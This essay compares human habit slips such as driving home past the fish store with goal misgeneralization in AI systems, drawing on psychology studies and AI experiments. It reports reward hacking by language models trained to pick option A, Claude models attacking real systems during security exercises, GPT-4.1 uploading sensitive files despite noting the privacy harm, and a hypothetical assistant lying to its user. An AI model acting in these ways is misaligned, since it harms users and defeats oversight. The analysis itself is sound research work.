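Shah and colleagues found an early example of goal misgeneralization in a language model. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions with two unknown variables. In each example, the computer's replies requested the value of each variable before giving the answer. When the researchers then prompted Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, its first reply was "What's 6?"

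Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment much closer to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them with the correct answer always at option A. The models were rewarded only for correct answers, but they could get the reward by choosing A without solving the problem. The models were then tested on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

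One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the questions right, about the same as always choosing A. The same model trained on shuffled options got 67 per cent right. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but size was not the only factor, since Llama 3.1-8B, which is also larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 82 to 31 per cent.

Some models worked out the correct number but then chose A. An automatic check found the correct number in the working but a wrong final choice on 29 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. A language model acting as judge put these figures at 43 and 66 per cent, so the exact rates are uncertain. But these cases are good evidence that the models could still do the mathematics, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

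It is more doubtful that choosing A was a goal. The minimax regret paper distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a shortcut reward, from learning a shortcut policy, and "always choose A" looks more like a shortcut policy. However, the tendency carried over to other subjects. In a small test covering biology, logic and other topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 72 to 80 per cent of questions, up from 24 to 32 per cent. Further training on shuffled options removed the tendency in some models but not in others.

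### Familiar answers to altered problems

Ordinary training can also leave a language model with strong associations between well-known problems and their solutions. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested this with 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, changing a condition in each so that the usual solution is wrong. In one puzzle, based on a famous problem about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One model decided that the infertility must be temporary and gave the usual answer for a growing population.

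The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Some systems could run in either mode.

| Model without long reasoning → with it | Altered puzzles correct without it | Altered puzzles correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
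| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |

Long reasoning gave the models more opportunity to reject the stated condition. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its score on altered competition problems from 30 to 51 per cent, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73 to 29 per cent.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable guesses about what the user meant, because one odd word in a famous puzzle could be a typo. But hints to take the altered competition problems as written raised Qwen3-32B's score to only 36–43 per cent.

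*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar weakness in eleven models, which solved 25 classic puzzles almost perfectly but did worse than people on altered versions. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues' *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared nine models with 100 people on riddles that need a trick, such as realizing that the "Friday" on which a cowboy rides out of town is his horse, and on altered versions where the plain answer is correct. In the altered cowboy riddle, he arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. The models averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered riddles, while the people scored 50.5 and 80.5 per cent. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

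The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly adapted to the altered riddles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that several models gave the famous answer to a reversed probability puzzle, and that models that did not reason step by step did worst on altered problems overall. Jang and colleagues had found roughly the opposite a year earlier, so long reasoning does not always make a model more rigid. The companies behind the three named models have since released newer ones, which may no longer have this weakness.

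Medical researchers have borrowed the term "Einstellung effect" from experiments with water jugs and chess players. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) attributed some failures of language models to this effect. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for it with 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair kept most of the patient's story but changed the decisive evidence, so a different diagnosis became correct.

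GPT-5 diagnosed 54 per cent of the original cases correctly. When those cases were altered, it repeated the old diagnosis 52 per cent of the time, gave the new one 29 per cent of the time and named another disease in the rest. Among the cases they had first diagnosed correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis 43 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61 per cent. The researchers chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and the models misdiagnosed nearly half of the originals or more. Some of the repeated diagnoses may therefore reflect weak medical judgement rather than a familiar answer overriding the evidence.

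### Models that misread a real network as a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the same evidence, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Clearer signs that the system was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model tested its surroundings, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped its attack when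 it found out otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but it now describes biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The investigation does not establish whether the models had become used to simulated exercises and carried on as usual. It found no single root cause, biased reasoning did not increase over the training runs that Anthropic examined, and the false instruction could have misled a model with no such habit.

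## Whether capture errors are goal misgeneralization or capability failure

A driver who sets out for the fish store but arrives home has driven well to the wrong place. This error resembles the behavior of the CoinRun agent, which ran skilfully past the coin to the end of the level. But the driver wanted fish, or would have said so if asked, while there is no obvious sense in which the agent wanted the coin.

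Researchers have compared people with misgeneralizing AI systems, though not when discussing slips. Langosco and colleagues point out that evolution favoured people who had many descendants, yet people care more about food and love, which used to go together with having descendants. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the training process. Someone who prefers rich food to a large family is doing what they meant to do, so they have not slipped.

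Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of capture errors with goal misgeneralization, so the three arguments below, the sorting of cases and the proposed experiment are new, though they rely on published definitions and findings.

### A robot that moves the wrong dish

The closest AI parallel to a capture error comes from robotics. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied policies that control a robot arm from a camera image and a written instruction. The policies had learned a set of tasks from demonstrations, including putting a bowl on a cabinet. When the instruction called for a plate instead, the arm could still grasp the bowl cleanly and put it on the cabinet.

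The researchers ran one policy, π0.5, 381 times after changing the instruction or the positions of objects. In 69 per cent of the runs, the arm followed a familiar routine, usually the one for the original task but sometimes one for another. In 27 per cent, it did or nearly did what the new situation required. Its movements lost all structure in only 4 per cent.

The policy was still using its camera, since the arm followed the target object when the researchers moved it 10 centimetres. In all nine runs where they both swapped and shifted the objects, the arm reached for whichever object was near the usual place instead of the one named in the instruction. Similarly, a driver captured by habit still stops for red lights and steers around parked cars on the way to the wrong destination.

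The researchers also replaced the policy's internal state with one from a different task. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement. The internal state therefore helps determine where the arm goes, but the experiment doesn't show whether it represents a target or just selects a routine.

### The case for capability failure

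The first answer is that the driver had the right goal and failed to carry it out:

1. The driver still intends to buy fish on reaching the junction.
2. That intention fails to control the driving.
3. Failing to carry out a goal that one still has is a failure of capability.

People's reactions to their slips support the first premise. A driver who notices the error usually turns round or is annoyed, and doesn't need to be persuaded that they wanted fish.

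Mylopoulos explains how the second premise could be true. She distinguishes distal intentions, which concern later actions, from proximal intentions, which guide current ones. A slip violates a proximal intention. In her account, such an intention contains a concept of an action that the person has learned by doing it. The concept points to a motor schema in long-term memory, which stores what is the same each time, such as opening the hand before closing it around an object, and leaves open details such as the direction of the reach.

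Selective attention supplies the schema's missing details, and sustained attention keeps the right schema active. When someone pours orange juice on their cereal, the right schema is active but they have picked the wrong carton. When someone goes to the kitchen sink to wash a dish and washes their hands instead, a different schema has become active.

Mylopoulos agrees with Amaya that the intention still shapes a slip. A person who puts the gum wrapper in their mouth and throws away the gum would have acted differently if they had meant to offer the gum to a friend. But she thinks the explanation has to come from the schemas and attention that underlie a habit, not from the habit alone.

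Her evidence that sustained attention matters comes from a task in which people press a key for every digit except 3. People who report more everyday slips on a questionnaire tend to do worse. When the experimenters put the 3s closer together and made other changes that reduced the demand on sustained attention, the task no longer distinguished these people from others, even though everyone still had to hold back on each 3. This suggests that keeping the task in mind matters more than suppressing the wrong response. However, pressing a key at the wrong moment is very different from driving to the wrong place, and the questionnaire covered many kinds of slip, not only capture errors.

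Mylopoulos's account fits the kitchen sink example better than the fish store example. A driver who leaves work planning to stop at the fish store has a distal intention. If they are thinking about something else at the junction, that plan may never become an intention to turn now. The driver then has the right plan in memory, but it is not yet guiding their actions, so the first premise is true only in a weak sense.

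The third premise is easier to dispute. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. A passenger could get the driver to do the errand just by saying "fish" before the junction. By that standard, the driver was capable of the errand all along, and the slip was not a capability failure.

One can reply that remembering an errand at the right junction is an ability, and that this ability failed. That is reasonable, but it blurs the line between capabilities and goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap in AI agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Estimating this well takes ability, but a bad estimate can lead the agent to pursue a target it should have rejected, so a failure of ability can look like a wrong goal.

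### The case for goal misgeneralization

The second answer starts from the skill that the driver keeps:

1. The driver could have driven to the fish store.
2. What they did instead fits a different goal, getting home.
3. On most earlier drives getting home was what they wanted, so practice rewarded following the usual road.
4. Today the plan and the usual road separate, and the driver follows the road.

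This seems to meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which does not require a system to represent a goal or want anything.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how a system can come to pursue something that used to be useful. Their agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Going straight home is similar because it is usually, but not always, part of a successful evening.

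Goal misgeneralization means that a system has learned the wrong goal, which does not fit well with a commuter who remembers to stop at the shop on eight errands out of ten. If practice had taught them the wrong goal, they should miss the shop nearly every time. It is more likely that they were paying less attention on the two errands when they forgot.

Langosco and colleagues' definition supports this objection, because a policy must earn little of the intended reward to count as misgeneralizing. The commuter earns most of that reward over all ten errands. The two failures fit the definition only if we treat them as if they came from a separate policy.

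### The dispute over whether habits have goals

In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue that we need not suppose any behaviour is purposeless. In their view, people adjust their habits slowly because they pay less attention to the consequences, and a habit that outlasts its original goal has probably become attached to a different one.

*Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, a 2020 post by the science blogger Neuroskeptic, quotes how they apply this to a driver who should have stopped to shop on the way home. They see two competing goals, and the "situationally activated going-home goal" prevails unless the driver uses enough control to inhibit it. On this view the driver does have the goal of getting home, so the second answer doesn't need a loose definition of a goal.

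Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, reply that a goal may have led the person to learn a response but need not be active when they repeat it. They also object that nobody could refute the goal theory, because if an experiment rules out one goal, a supporter can always suggest another.

For example, habitual cinema-goers kept eating stale popcorn. De Houwer suggested that they might value eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that such people should then have said they liked the stale popcorn more, which they did not. This reply is not quite decisive, since someone can dislike the popcorn and still enjoy the ritual.

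More direct tests also give conflicting results. In one study that Wood and colleagues cite, frequent runners recognised words such as "jogging" faster after subliminally seeing the name of a place where they usually ran. Reminders of their own goals for running had no such effect, which suggests that places had replaced goals as the cue. But Aarts and Dijksterhuis found in 2000 that habitual responses such as cycling came to mind automatically only after people had thought of a relevant goal, such as attending a class. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, object that those experiments measured judgements about behaviour rather than behaviour itself. The same objection applies to the study of runners, which measured word recognition.

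A study of students who moved to a new university did measure their later behavior. Students who could exercise in a similar setting after the move kept up their exercise habits whatever their intentions. When the setting changed, only those with strong intentions continued. This supports Wood and colleagues, although the students were not randomly assigned to similar or different settings.

The two sides have also disagreed about the same data. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues object that devaluation tests may target the wrong outcome. In their experiments, people learned to press keys for points and were then told that different responses would earn points. They adapted flexibly even after long practice.

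Wood and colleagues obtained the reaction times from these experiments and found that people were slower on the items meant to encourage habits. In their fitted model, the difference was about 200 milliseconds just after the change and had almost disappeared 36 trials later. They think people were holding back the old response. But everyone had practised all the items extensively, so the slower items might simply have been more confusing. The original researchers replied in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that the reanalysis was misleading and that a finer analysis supports the goal theory.

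The dispute is unresolved, but the two sides agree on more than it seems. Wood and colleagues accept that habits can serve people's goals and that people can override their habits, while Kruglanski and Szumowska accept that a situation can trigger behaviour automatically. The two sides disagree about whether the situation activates a response or a goal, and Neuroskeptic reasonably asks how the two theories' predictions differ.

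### The case for neither

If Wood and colleagues are right, a third answer becomes possible:

1. The driver's turn towards home comes from a stored link between the junction and a response.
2. That link does not represent getting home or any other outcome.
3. Something that represents no outcome has no goal, so it cannot have the wrong one.
4. The driver's skills are intact, so this is not a capability failure either.

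Anyone who uses the strict laboratory definition of habit would naturally give this answer. It also explains why asking what the driver "really wanted" at the junction can feel misguided, since the turn may not have come from anything they wanted.

The third premise excludes too much. If a goal has to be a represented outcome, nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, had one. Anyone who gives the third answer for the driver should also give it for many AI systems, or explain why the two cases need different standards.

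The first premise is also uncertain. Laboratory experiments have not reliably produced such outcome-blind habits in healthy volunteers. A goal of getting home could also explain the whole drive just as well as a chain of links could.

### The person or the habit as the agent

The first two answers describe different agents. If the agent is the whole person, that person intended to buy fish and had the necessary driving skill, but did not remember the goal in time. "Capability failure" is then the better description, provided that remembering counts as a capability.

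If the agent is the habitual process, it never had the goal of buying fish. It learned from hundreds of drives on which the usual road was the right one, and it may have no access to today's plan. The person is then like a designer whose system performs well in training but later does something unwanted. Whether this is goal misgeneralization or the third answer depends on whether the process aims at getting home.

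AI researchers also divide agents in this way. The CoinRun agent's actor ran through the end wall, even though its critic assigned the highest value to that wall. Langosco and colleagues treated this mismatch as another example of goal misgeneralization, in which one part of an agent fails to learn what another part values.

However, it may not be possible to separate a person from their habits. Hommel (2019) argues in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* that almost every action is both willed and habitual. The driver chose to get into the car and is steering around traffic, and it would be odd to assign one movement of the wheel to the person and the next to the habit. Treating the habit as an agent is a useful way to ask what practice has taught someone, but it doesn't show that the habit is a separate agent.

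### Five errors, more than one class

Even once we have decided which agent we mean, the other errors that people make in familiar tasks do not all fall into the same category as the drive home example. In the table, "capability" has its broad sense, which includes remembering and noticing.

| Error | Did the person still have the right goal? | Did the behaviour lead to a different familiar end? | Most plausible class |
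|---|---|---|---|
| Driving home without the fish | Yes, but it was probably out of mind | Yes, getting home | Capability failure for the person, possibly goal misgeneralization for the habit |
| Driving a double-decker under a low bridge | Yes | No | Capability failure |
| Leaving a card in a cash machine | Yes | No | Capability failure |
| Typing text into an editor in command mode | Yes | No | Capability failure |
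| Pressing a key for a snack one no longer wants | Yes, if it was to avoid useless effort | Unclear | Neither, if the cue alone drives the pressing |

The Welsh bus driver was on the right road for his passengers but, if his statement at the inquest was accurate, forgot that this bus was too tall for it. Attributing to him a misgeneralized goal of taking the usual road adds nothing to that explanation, and any repeated behaviour can be attributed to some goal of that kind.

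Leaving a card in a cash machine or typing in the wrong mode serves no competing goal. A reminder about the card or the mode would correct the error without changing the person's goal.

The snack case is the hardest to classify because it may not involve an error. Some volunteers who keep pressing probably still want the snack. The third answer fits well if someone no longer wants it and presses only because the screen looks familiar. Pressing driven by a stored value would be an intermediate case, because that value records how good pressing has been but not which snack pressing produces.

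The drive home is the only example in which the person clearly acts with intact skill but reaches a familiar outcome other than the intended one. It is therefore the best candidate for goal misgeneralization, and the case where an experiment would be most useful.

### Blocking the road home

Suppose an experimenter waits until a driver has missed the turn for the fish store and then closes the usual road home. The driver could do one of three things:

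- They find another way home, perhaps by a road they have never used, and still do not think of the fish. This suggests that they have the goal of getting home.
- They stop in confusion, or try to continue with the next practised turn although it no longer leads home. This suggests that a routine was running without a goal.
- They remember the fish. This suggests that the original intention was still available, but says little about what had been controlling the driving.

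The reasoning behind the test comes from psychology and AI. Neal and colleagues treat switching from one means to another as a sign that a goal is driving behaviour, whereas a habit is tied to one response. Langosco and colleagues' formal test likewise distinguished an agent that headed for the old goal square from one that had only memorized a route.

Kruglanski and Szumowska describe a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and then goes to another door. They say that a leftover goal of using the old entrance had overridden the goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues, who retell the case, say that a habit took him to the old door and that the barrier then activated a conscious goal. The example doesn't show which explanation is right because both doors lead to the office he wanted to reach. The fish store example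 is a better test because the driver's plan and the habit lead to different places.

Wood and colleagues' interpretation also reveals the main weakness of the experiment, which is that the closed road could itself give the driver a goal. A driver with no destination in mind might notice the barrier, look around, recognise the road home and conclude that they were going home. If they then found another route, they would be pursuing a goal they had formed only after seeing the barrier.

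Timing could help separate these explanations. A driving simulator experiment could close the road home and compare captured drivers with people who had meant to go home from the start. If both groups switch to another road home equally quickly, the captured drivers probably already had the goal of getting home. A longer pause among captured drivers would suggest that they had to work out where they were going. The closure should be as undramatic as possible, such as a lane that ends, because a police roadblock would probably remind captured drivers of their original errand.

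If drivers miss the store twice in ten trips, the experiment would need about 500 trips to obtain 100 captured drivers, and many of those drivers may remember the fish at the barrier. Distraction could make slips more frequent, but too much of it might also prevent drivers from finding another route, which would look like the absence of a goal.

The same test would be easier to run on Chen and colleagues' robots. The arm can follow a bowl that has moved 10 centimetres, which shows that it can adjust a movement but not that it can switch to a different means. An experimenter could block the usual path to the wrong bowl and see whether the arm reaches it by a path that wasn't in any demonstration.

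### How people differ from the AI systems

The most important difference is that a person who slips still has another intention and can return to it. The driver who planned to buy fish can change course as soon as they notice the wrong road. The CoinRun agent has shown no sign of a comparable intention to get the coin, which was only its designers' goal.

This contrast is less sharp for newer systems that reason in words. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studied AI agents that operate a computer. In one case, GPT-4.1 correctly reasoned that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would violate privacy, then uploaded them anyway. In another, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about where to click but not about whether the task was harmful, a little like a driver who watches the road and forgets the errand. But people usually stop a slip once they recognise it, whereas GPT-4.1 had recognised the problem before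 it acted.

Shah and colleagues imagine a more serious version, in which an AI assistant has learned to book restaurant meetings for a user named Alice. During a pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to talk her into meeting at the restaurant, even lying about the risk of infection. An absent-minded human assistant might also book the restaurant, but would apologise and change the booking when Alice objected. An assistant with the wrong goal can instead use her objection to work out what it must overcome to get her to the restaurant.

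Slips and misgeneralized goals also need different corrections. Chen and colleagues' robots receive the instruction each time they compute their next movements, so they cannot forget it as a driver forgets the fish. To improve the robots, the researchers had to include demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. On a real robot arm, this training raised success with objects in new positions from 3 attempts in 40 to 35 in 40, with the same total number of demonstrations. A driver who misses the detour may already have made it many times, and would need only a reminder at the junction.

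Finally, the CoinRun agent's failure was more regular than a capture error. The agent ran through the end wall every time it got there, whereas a person with an equally strong habit gets the errand right on one day and wrong on the next. One failure may therefore reveal a good deal about what an AI system has learned, but much less about what the driver wants.
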